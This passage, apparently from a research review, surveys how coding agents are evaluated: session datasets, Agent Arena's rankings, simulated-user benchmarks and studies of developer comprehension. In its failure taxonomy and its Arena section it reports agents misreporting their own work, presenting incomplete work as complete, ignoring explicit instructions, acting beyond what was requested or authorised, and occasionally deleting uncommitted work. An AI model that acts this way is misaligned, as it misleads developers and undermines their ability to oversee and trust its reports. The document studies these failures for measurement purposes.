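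These numbers are close to the real averages, 59.4% for coding efficiency and 65.4% for code survival. Most of the loss came from developers deleting 29.8% of all the lines that agents wrote. The averages cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to their commits.

In the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, coding efficiency was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the dataset also changed. The number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

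### Does discarded code mean wasted work?

The code survival rate, like persistence for completion tools, doesn't count code that helps the developer but isn't kept. Developers in the role survey most wanted to give agents the task of writing throwaway prototypes. If an agent writes three prototypes of 100 lines each and the developer commits one of them, its coding efficiency is 33%, even though it did exactly what the developer wanted.

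Baumann and colleagues also checked whether developers delete an agent's lines and then use the same idea elsewhere in another form. In 92 of the 100 deletions they examined, the code did not reappear in the commit at all, so line-by-line tracking misses little reused code. The check can't measure how often developers learned something from a draft before deleting it.

High survival can also mean that developers checked the code less carefully. In vibe coding sessions, 69.9% of the agent's net output survived, compared with 62.6% in collaborative sessions. Less careful checking could explain the difference, but so could better code from the agents. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the project before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines in vibe coding and 0.15 in collaborative coding.

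This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because developers may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of the findings, so the difference may also depend heavily on a few habits. Still, a company that rewarded teams for a high survival rate could be rewarding them for not reading the code.

### Cost per 100 committed lines

Baumann and colleagues also calculated what the agent's use of the model cost for each 100 lines committed:

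cost per 100 lines = 100 × cost of the session / all committed lines

Collaborative sessions had the lowest median cost, at $0.92, compared with $1.33 for sessions in which the developer wrote all the committed code and $2.71 for vibe coding. They were also the fastest, at 5.5 minutes per 100 lines compared with 10.7 for vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push towards fully autonomous agents may therefore be counterproductive.

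The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it also counts the lines that the developer typed. Suppose an agent writes 50 lines for $1 and the developer types another 50. The cost is $1 per 100 lines, but it would be $2 if the agent wrote all 100 at the same rate, even though the agent would be no less efficient. The time measure has a similar problem, since it leaves out coding that the developer does before or after the session. Both measures also make an agent look less efficient if it solves a problem in fewer lines.

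### How often developers push back

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An LLM classified each message as pushback or not, using the conversation before it as context.

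Despite pushback in half of all turns, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 when another LLM rated how successful each one was from 0 to 100. A session can evidently include frequent pushback and still produce a satisfactory result. The most common type of user in the dataset was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects details until the result is right.

The definition of pushback partly explains the rate. The LLM's instructions count a change of requirements, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. A developer who sees a working version and thinks of something better has therefore pushed back, although the agent did nothing wrong. The rate also depends on the task, and reached 74% for work on the visible part of a website or app, where developers may not know what they want until they see it.

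Interruptions are ambiguous for the same reason. In sessions with Claude Code, the agent can write a plan and then signal that it is ready to start. This signal made up 0.1% of all actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many developers who interrupted at this point had presumably read the plan and wanted to change it before the agent edited any files. The rule files that Dong and colleagues studied include instructions for agents to make this possible.

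The percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on an LLM's labels. Two human annotators agreed on whether there was any pushback in 94.4% of messages, but the LLM matched their final labels on only 79 of 100. If it is wrong about 21% of all messages, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from 25%, if all the errors are false alarms, to 67%, if all are missed cases. It is probably well inside that range because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

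The sessions aren't a random sample either. They come from volunteers who work on public projects and adopted a new tool early, and about 16% come from the project that develops the Entire tool itself. If a developer gives up and commits nothing, the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues estimate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each were scored zero.

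### What goes wrong in 16,118 episodes

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly describe the same developers. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with agents in code editors and on the command line.

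Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer then objected. An LLM read each session as a whole and had to quote the messages that supported each episode. It often reported problems that had not bothered the developer, so a second pass checked the evidence and discarded 46% of the episodes. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

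The 16,118 episodes fall into seven main categories. One episode can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Asking for confirmation after the developer has said not to |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 27.0% | Building endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
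| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Announcing a successful upload that in fact failed |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Breaking a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming stored temporary files for an error in one source file |
| Doing more than requested | 10.2% | Changing code in reply to a question about it |
| Running commands wrongly | 2.9% | Using an incorrect file path |

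Faulty code appears in fewer than one in five episodes. A unit test could catch many of those mistakes, but it wouldn't catch an agent that ignored a request to keep a change small. The table also separates corrections that signal a failure from those that are closer to ordinary joint work. If an agent breaks a clear instruction, the developer has to repeat it. When an agent misread the developer's intent, 44% of the cases were caused by a gap in the request, which the developer's reply then filled. Human partners also have to settle such details as they work.

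Misreported work is a more serious problem for collaboration than its place in the table suggests. A developer can divide the work with an agent and inspect only the result if the agent accurately reports what it has done. Otherwise, the developer has to check everything or risk missing a fault.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible effects were extra work for the developer and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work.

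Tang and colleagues could see how only 9.3% of episodes ended. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. They take this as evidence that safety depends on developers' oversight. But the comparison is biased, because an episode had to include an objection to be counted, so mistakes the agent fixed before the developer said anything would not appear in the data.

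The study also shows how much measured friction depends on the definition used. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes of friction per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted pushback in 46 of every 100 turns with a command-line agent. Some of the difference arises because one episode can include several objections. Tang and colleagues also counted only cases with clear evidence of a breakdown, while Baumann and colleagues included changes of mind. Both figures are valid, but quoting one without its definition could make the same agents look nearly ten times better or worse.

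Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell. Broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. One possible reason is that companies train agents on whether code passes its tests, which is easier to score than whether an agent respected a developer's wishes. Developers may also have changed how they used the tools, and the count leaves out those who fix an agent's code without commenting on it. The causes assigned to episodes are less certain than the categories, since the LLM's labels matched the experts' on 72% of episodes for cause and 84% for category.

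### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Developers in these datasets chose their own agents, so one agent may receive more complaints than another only because its users gave it harder work. In June 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models based on public use, launched Agent Arena, a ranking that avoids this problem. People bring their own tasks to its website, and the system randomly chooses which model runs the agent.

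At launch, Arena scored five signals:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise versus complaint: whether messages such as "looks great" outnumber messages such as "this is broken".
- Steerability: whether the agent fixes a problem after the user corrects it.
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needs to get past an error of its own on the command line.
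- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the result:

effect of a model = average result in its sessions − average result across all models

For example, if users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 62%, that model's effect is 8 percentage points. Models are assigned at random, so hard tasks and demanding users should be spread evenly among them. By August 2026, the ranking covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026). The same method could compare instructions or tools, but at launch Arena ranked only the main model.

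Steerability is the signal most directly concerned with collaboration. In the original version, a correction counted as successful if the user accepted the agent's fix, and as unsuccessful if the user rejected it or gave up:

steerability = successful corrections / all corrections

Until 30 September 2026, Arena scored models by the share of user corrections they handled well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a flaw in this formula, which could favor a model that needed more corrections. For example, a model that needed ten corrections and handled nine well would score 90%, while one that needed two and handled one well would score 50%, although users had to correct the first model five times as often. The new score covers every reply that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit when it needs no correction. Repeated corrections lower the score more than a single correction that the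 model resolves at once.

The first version treats corrections as a normal part of the work and measures only how the agent responds to them. The second also counts the need for a correction as a negative, which is reasonable when the agent has misread a clear request but less so when the user has changed their mind.

The original formula also lost some of the benefit of random assignment. Users get a model at random, but the model's behaviour then affects which sessions contain a correction. A model that makes only difficult mistakes receives only difficult corrections, which makes its score look worse. Bash recovery had the same weakness, because it covered only sessions with an error. In October, Arena replaced that measure with the share of commands that fail through the agent's own fault.

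Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that a signal is valid. Users may approve a task because the agent wrongly told them it was finished, and Arena observed agents presenting incomplete work as complete. In October, it added a separate ranking for such behaviour, which also covers actions the user had not authorised. Arena now describes its main index as using four signals, which no longer include tool hallucination.

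The overall ranking is also a weak guide to how well models perform at programming. In one week before the launch, writing code made up 17.5% of 160,480 tasks and debugging another 8.9%. The rest included research, planning, documents and images. A model could rank highly because people like its reports, even if developers find it hard to work with. In August 2026, Arena added rankings for separate kinds of task, which are more useful to a software team.

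### Measures for teams

A company can track its own code over a longer period than a public ranking can cover. *Measuring collaboration quality with coding agents* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends that teams look beyond speed and track five things: how often they accept an agent's first attempt, how many rounds a task takes, how much code they rework after merging it, how many builds fail, and how much review the agent's work needs. Thoughtworks lists the idea as worth exploring but gives no data to show that teams with better scores collaborate better or produce better software.

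First-attempt acceptance and the number of rounds per task have the weaknesses seen in recorded sessions. A team can accept more first attempts by reviewing them less carefully, and a task may take many rounds because the developer wants to understand the code. Thoughtworks treats repeated back-and-forth as a chance to improve, but a team would have to read some of the conversations to know whether anything had gone wrong.

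Rework after merging helps with the first problem because it shows what happens to code after the team accepts it. If a team starts accepting 80% of first attempts instead of 50% and its rework stays the same, the agent's code has probably improved. If rework also rises, the team may be letting through mistakes it used to catch. Thoughtworks advises measuring whole teams rather than individuals. This also makes sense for review burden, since one developer can save time by accepting an agent's code quickly and leaving a colleague to find the faults.

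## Can a simulated user test how well an agent collaborates?

Agent Arena compares agents fairly by assigning them at random, but it needs a steady supply of people who bring their own work to its website. With a simulated user, researchers can give the same task to any number of agents. An LLM plays the developer by describing the task, looking at what the agent has done and replying. The scores are informative only if those replies resemble what a developer would have written, and in 2026 several teams tested whether they do.

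### Why replaying a recorded conversation doesn't work

Sending a new agent the developer's messages from a recorded session can't reliably stand in for a simulated user, because each message responds to something the original agent did. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a date bug, the agent writes a second date routine, and the developer replies, "use the existing routine instead". That reply makes no sense if a new agent uses the existing routine from the start, and the recording contains no relevant reply if the new agent makes a different mistake, such as breaking the login page.

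Researchers therefore give an LLM the developer's goals and let it respond to what the new agent does. In early versions of this approach, MINT and ConvCodeWorld added LLM-written feedback to standard coding exercises, and CodeAssistBench paired a simulated user with tasks from GitHub issues. *TOM-SWE* (2025) gave each simulated user a profile with its own coding preferences. All four built a conversation around an existing task instead of a recorded session.

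### How SWE-Together turns sessions into tasks

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), released by Meta in June, starts from 11,260 recorded sessions in four collections, the largest of which is SWE-chat. The researchers first kept sessions with several user messages and real code changes to a public project. An LLM then removed those whose main result depended on something outside the project, such as a live service. Finally, an agent rebuilt each remaining task in an isolated copy of the project as it was before the work began. These steps left 109 tasks, about 1% of the sessions.

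The simulated user receives a description of what the original developer wanted and the situations that led to each follow-up message. After every turn by the agent, it also gets a summary of what the agent said, did and changed. By default, it stays silent and the agent continues, but it can instead ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something outside the project. In the example above, the simulated user would mention the existing date routine only if the new agent had also written a second one.

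Wu and colleagues judge the final code with a rubric, a list of goals with weights that add up to 1. An LLM writes the rubric before any agent attempts the task, so it can't be tailored to a particular solution. An LLM judge then checks whether the finished project meets each goal. The score is the total weight of the goals met, and a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.85. If the goals have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the agent meets only the first two, it scores 0.80 and fails. This method accepts different solutions to the same problem, unlike some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, but it relies on an LLM's judgement.

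### User Correction

Two agents can produce equally good code after very different amounts of help. Wu and colleagues measure this help by having an LLM label every message from the simulated user. A correction states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only hints at a problem. They then calculate:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

Suppose the simulated user sends five messages in a session: two corrections ("the export button no longer works" and "you forgot the French version"), a nudge ("are you sure this handles an empty file?"), a new request ("now add a search box") and an instruction to commit the code. Each correction counts as 1 and the nudge as 0.2, so User Correction is 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. The new request adds nothing, which is an improvement on the pushback rate in SWE-chat, where a change of requirements counts as a correction.

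Wu and colleagues ran seven models twice on every task. Here pass@1 is the share of runs that reached the 0.85 threshold:

| Model | pass@1 | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The best model needed about 36% less correction than the worst. Its score of 63% is also closer to the practical maximum than it looks, because the code from the original sessions passed only 78% of the time. About 35% of the goals this code missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show.

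The weight of 0.2 makes five nudges equivalent to one correction. Wu and colleagues reason that a nudge is a softer kind of pressure, which justifies a weight below 1 but not 0.2 in particular. The choice of weight can change which agent looks better. An agent that receives one correction and four nudges scores 1.8, which is better than the 2.0 of an agent that receives two corrections. With a weight of 0.3, the first agent would score 2.2 and fall behind. Nudges may also take more effort than the weight implies, since a developer has to study the code to give a useful hint but can write "it still crashes" in seconds. Researchers could choose a better weight by asking developers how much effort each kind of message took.

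### What does User Correction add to correctness?

Across the seven models, the correlation between User Correction and pass@1 is −0.92. Stronger models need less correction, as we would expect if the measure works. The result wasn't inevitable, because corrections also help an agent finish the task, which would push the correlation in the other direction.

But the correlation is as strong as the one between pass@1 and the composite score in *Beyond Pass@k*, so User Correction likewise adds little for someone choosing between these models. The same mistakes can also affect both User Correction and pass@1. If an agent forgets the French version of a page, the simulated user may complain, and the judge will mark the goal as unmet if the agent never adds it.

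With only seven models, the true relationship could be much weaker. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.99, and the correlation weakens to −0.81 without MiniMax-2.7. The two rankings differ in the middle of the table, where both GLM models needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 but solved fewer tasks. They may be easier to work with than their pass rates suggest, but the gap is only about 0.05 corrections per session, so it could be chance.

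Model averages can also hide differences between sessions. An agent might solve one task after four corrections and another after none, and a developer would notice the difference even if the agent's averages matched a rival's. User Correction is therefore most useful for comparing runs that end with equally good code. *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, which also tests agents with simulated users but rates dialogue quality separately, found that better coding models were not always better at dialogue. Collaboration scores may therefore track correctness less closely when they measure something other than the number of corrections.

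### Revealing the requirements one at a time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out what a developer wants from a vague request. It uses 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks that normally provide full instructions. Its simulated user instead begins with a short outline, inspects the agent's work and reveals the remaining requirements gradually. This user is modelled on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat. It can search the project's files, so it can complain about the code itself as well as the agent's description of it. The original tests and rubrics still determine whether the agent succeeds, regardless of the simulated user's feedback.

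| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when they had to discover the requirements. Most of this drop remained when Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the nitpicking user with a neutral one that hands over the requirements when the agent asks. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user and 25.3% with the nitpicker. The agents seem to have had more trouble holding a conversation at all than dealing with a demanding user.

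An LLM classified the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful sessions. Programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Forgetting requirements is a failure of collaboration, and a test with complete instructions would largely miss it because the agent can reread the instructions. But about 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. The test caused those failures, so the scores in the right-hand column are somewhat too low.

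The ranking also depends on which LLM plays the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% and GPT-5.5 solved 24.0%. Each model did better with a simulated user from the other company, so these results show no sign of LLMs favouring their own family. But the differences are only a few of the 75 tasks and could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was a more thorough user than Opus 4.7. It sent more messages and, in most cases, inspected the files about four or five times as often.

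### How PersonaCodeBench turns a persona into requirements

SWE-Interact has one type of user, but people can want different things from the same repair. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) pairs coding tasks with personas, which are descriptions of a user's role, skills, preferences and working conditions. The personas include a student who needs explanations, a shop owner who can't install software, and a first-time contributor to an open-source project.

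Wang and colleagues turn parts of each persona into checkable requirements. The first-time contributor, for example, may need the agent to keep its changes separate from existing ones, explain the repair and report accurately which tests it ran. Before the session, they decide when the simulated user will reveal each requirement and what evidence would satisfy it. A preference about tone affects how the simulated user writes, but it affects the agent's score only if it has become an explicit requirement.

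During the session, an LLM checks whether the agent has met the current requirement. If it hasn't, the simulated user says what is missing and the agent can try again. Once it has, a separate program lets the simulated user reveal the next requirement. The agent earns a "joint pass" only if the final code passes the original task's checks, the work meets every mandatory persona requirement, and the session stays within its time limit and follows the other rules.

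In one session, an agent repaired a caching feature for a first-time contributor. The code passed its tests and the judge accepted the explanation of the repair, but the agent still failed because its list of changes didn't properly separate its own work from an existing file, and its report left out earlier failed test attempts. A correctness test would not have detected these reporting errors, which could embarrass a newcomer when the project's maintainers review the change.

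The public version contains 100 tasks with 186 added requirements. The best reported result was 48%, by GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 42%, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 40%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 39%. These models are newer than those in the published SWE-Together and SWE-Interact results, but the percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and passing conditions differ. Scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the original tasks. GPT-6 Astra's joint pass rate was 80.8% on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro but 17.4% on tasks from Terminal-Bench 3, which tests demanding command-line work.

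Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that a reference agent, GPT-6 Luna, could solve normally but failed once they added a persona, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often agents satisfy users in general. GPT-6 Luna solved 45% of the tasks without personas, while its joint pass rate with them was 19%. The added requirements can therefore make a task much harder, but the gap would probably be smaller on tasks chosen at random. The joint pass rate rose only to 20% when the simulated user listed all the requirements in the first message, so revealing them late was apparently not the main problem.

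The persona requirements add information to a correctness test. In 1,962 complete records from different models and settings, 874 runs passed the original task's checks, but 179 of those (20.5%) failed the persona requirements. Of the 1,088 runs that failed the original checks, 491 (45%) met the persona requirements. The correlation between the two results is about 0.35. This isn't directly comparable with the −0.92 for User Correction, because averages for whole models usually correlate more strongly than single runs, but it is low enough that an agent could be good at one and bad at the other.

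How well the score captures those requirements depends on the judge. Two software engineers reviewed 148 of its decisions, most of them made during sessions, and settled their disagreements through a separate process. The judge agreed with the engineers on an estimated 71% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. It recognised only about three-quarters of the requirements the engineers considered satisfied, so it probably failed some agents unfairly.

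Wang and colleagues call the result a proxy for explicit expectations and say that human satisfaction needs separate validation. An explanation can contain everything the requirement lists and still confuse the student. A real shop owner might also happily accept a repair that breaks a listed rule.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

To test how realistic their simulated user was, Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulation. The annotators mistook the simulation for the real developer in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

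However, a convincing conversation is not enough, because the simulated user can sound human by repeating the original developer's messages, which are in its instructions. The test also doesn't show whether the developer would have objected to a mistake that only the new agent made.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this more directly with 89 recorded sessions. They replayed each session with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. A good simulated user should make the careful agent look better. Kim and colleagues scored each replay by the share of goals that the agent met, adjusted for the number of messages it needed:

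adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The score counts only messages sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals after three messages and the real developer sent five, the score is 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2. With SWE-Together's simulated user, the careful agent, which avoids known mistakes, won 55.6% of its comparisons with an agent that repeats them. With a version of SWE-Interact's simulated user, it won 50.6%. Neither result was distinguishable from chance, so these tests are weak measures of collaboration.

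In 96.1% of SWE-Together's replays, the simulated user passively accepted the work or told the agent to continue in at least one turn, because the new agent had departed from the recorded session and none of the recorded messages fitted. User Correction could therefore favour an agent that makes unusual mistakes over one that makes the mistakes in the recording. In 70.2% of replays, SWE-Interact's simulated user asked for extra work that the real developer had never requested.

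Kim and colleagues built their own simulated user to solve this problem. It works from a list rather than a script, and the list covers what the developer wanted, the standards for accepting each result, and the conditions that led the developer to raise or drop a request. With this simulated user, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, significantly more than chance. The results may favour their design over SWE-Interact's, since they devised the test and had to adapt SWE-Interact's simulated user to a kind of task it wasn't made for. Even their simulated user's replies scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real developers wrote.

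They also used it to rank five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 58 SWE-Together tasks. The order was closer to Agent Arena's ranking, which comes from real users, than to the other published rankings they checked. But which model was best depended on how developers worked, such as whether they gave the details at the start or raised them later. A single ranking may therefore mislead a developer whose habits are unusual.

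Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing checks could detect a bad simulated user. They introduced ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. Checks adapted from SWE-Together detected six of the ten. None of the four sets of checks they examined detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues then proposed checks that detected all ten faults, but this result is less impressive because they designed the checks in response to these gaps.

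In a comparison of six simulated users on 351 real sessions, none was best at everything. The one that ranked agents most accurately did not behave the most like real people. A simulated user can therefore be lifelike enough that annotators can't spot it and still rank agents poorly.

The largest comparison with people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLMs, acting as users, with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The LLMs were more cooperative than the people and differed less from one another. They gave more information at the start, complained less when something went wrong, and often rated the agents more generously. Developers who use coding agents push back often, so an overly polite simulated user could be even less realistic in programming. SWE-Interact's nitpicker is an attempt to correct this.

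Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation*, a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, that simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

### What simulated users leave out

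Real developers can interrupt an agent while it works, but the simulated user in SWE-Together has to wait until the agent finishes its turn. The simulated user also can't see the screen, so it can't point out that a button is in the wrong place, even though developers push back most often on the visible parts of websites and apps.

Neither SWE-Together nor SWE-Interact lets the simulated user edit the code, and SWE-Together leaves out sessions in which the human wrote most of the final change. These restrictions exclude much of the work that most resembles pair programming. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests some of this work with a simulated user that edits the code while the agent is working on it. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Some agents didn't notice the edit, some accepted it even though it was wrong, and others changed it without checking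 the result again. A test that only lets the user send messages would not reveal these failures.

Simulated users don't get tired. The one in SWE-Interact keeps going until it has given the agent every requirement, as long as the agent continues, and one session lasted for 27 user messages. A person might have given up and written the code by hand. Kim and colleagues' simulated user abandons a request when the agent makes no progress for several turns, but this fixed rule doesn't reflect how patient a particular developer is.

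A change of mind is harder to simulate. Kim and colleagues' simulated user can drop a request if the recording shows what led the developer to drop it, but it can't reproduce an idea that the developer would have had only after seeing the new agent's work. In PersonaCodeBench, the simulated user can't add requirements of its own, because Wang and colleagues fix them all before the session starts. They need this restriction to compare agents on the same task. If each agent's work led the simulated user to ask for a different program, an agent might score higher only because it received an easier request.

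## Do developers understand the code and learn from the assistant?

A simulated user can check whether an agent delivers what someone asked for, but not what a real person knows once the agent has finished. Suppose Ana asks an agent to add password resets to a website. Afterwards, she may be unable to explain how the new code works, or to write a similar feature for another site next month. She may still have picked up a useful fact along the way, such as why reset links should expire. Studies of coding assistants often treat these outcomes as one, although researchers measure them differently:

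| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding one's own code | Questions about that code, or a task that extends it without the agent |
| Lasting skill | A quiz or new problems without the assistant, ideally after a delay |
| Exchange of knowledge during the work | Counting and classifying exchanges in a recorded session |

A good result on one measure of understanding or learning doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, an expert in web security could write a password reset by hand and still not know what is in the file that a coding agent produced.

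### Questions about a person's own code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well people understand a program they have just finished. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

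Every student's program was different, so an LLM wrote 12 questions for each student from their own files. The students answered from memory, apart from any snippets that the questions displayed. One question concerned the line of text on the page that announces whose turn it is. The game's script finds this line by its name, `status`. If someone renamed it `game-status` on the page but left the script alone, what would happen? (The line would never update.)

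Students with the agent met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner than students with the chatbot, but did much worse on the questions. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores) was over 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.80 means the average chatbot user did better than about 79% of the agent users.

The gap depended on the type of question:

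| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was on the question that asked which of two equivalent snippets the program contained, but this question is the weakest evidence about understanding. Students had to remember which version was in the program, and people remember what they typed. Agent users did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing. The question about purpose is more informative because students could see the snippet and only had to explain it. On the last question, about how the game would behave, the groups were almost equal. Agent users apparently knew what their game would do but knew less about the code that produced that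 behavior.

The agent's programs were also longer, averaging 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for the chatbot group. Among agent users, those with shorter programs tended to score higher, so part of the gap may come from having more code to learn rather than from typing less of it.

Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who let edits through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The first group had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the study (71% compared with 60%), so careful review may not be what raised their scores. About 79% of all requests to the agent just copied requirements from the task.

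Students who used an agent reported understanding their code less well than those who used a chatbot. Across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. Developers may therefore judge their own understanding better than they judge how much time an assistant saves them, perhaps because they notice when they can't explain something.

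Students still preferred the agent to the chatbot, so a satisfaction survey would favour the tool that left people understanding less. Even the students who had just used the chatbot rated it 2.7 out of 5 on average as a tool for future tasks, compared with 3.9 for an agent and 4.1 for the option to switch between the two.

### Why the extension result reverses

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game by adding a second way to win (occupying all four corners), colouring the symbols and creating a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this task, so the former agent users had to write code themselves. Only 16% of the students said they had expected to be asked to extend their program.

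The former agent users scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When Balepur and colleagues then compared students whose first programs had been equally successful, the former agent users did worse.

The result reverses because the agent affected the second task in two opposite ways. It gave students a better program to start from. A student whose first game couldn't place symbols on the board, for example, would lose the points for colouring them unless they first repaired the game. But agent users also understood their programs less well, which made them harder to extend. Balepur and colleagues estimated both effects with a path model, a set of linked equations that divides a total difference into separate routes:

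| Route from the agent to the extension score | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Through a better first program | +17.7 |
| Through lower comprehension | −20.4 |
| Any other route | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

Comparing students with equally good first programs removes the first route. The effects through the other two routes add up to −13.9, so the agent's small advantage becomes a disadvantage.

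Differences in skill may bias this comparison. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built better games, whereas nearly everyone did well with the agent. A chatbot user who did as well as a typical agent user on the first task was therefore probably the stronger programmer, and would have done better on the second task anyway. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for scores on the earlier quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every difference in skill. The estimated effect of comprehension has the same weakness, because comprehension wasn't randomly assigned.

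The simple comparison, which is more reliable, found that students who had used the agent extended their programs about as well as the others, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The experiment covered only students and one small website, and the comparison group also had some help from AI.

### Changing an unfamiliar project

Professional developers spend much of their time on code that other people wrote. To study this kind of work, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (*Faster but Not Wiser*, 2025) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a sports website with 3,818 lines of code, one without Copilot and one with it. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the existing code.

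With Copilot, participants passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and did the first part of the work in half the time. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the project better when they used Copilot, which should have raised their second comprehension score. The study is too small to rule out a moderate loss of understanding. It shows that test results can improve a lot with no measurable gain in understanding, so a teacher can't infer understanding from test results.

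When using Copilot, students who scored higher on the questions switched from writing code to looking back over it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this checking may help people understand the code, though students who already understand it may also find it easier to check.

### Learning a new programming library

A developer loses little by forgetting the details of one program if they have learned something they can use in the next. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this kind of learning with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. The developers had 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others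 had only the instructions and web search.

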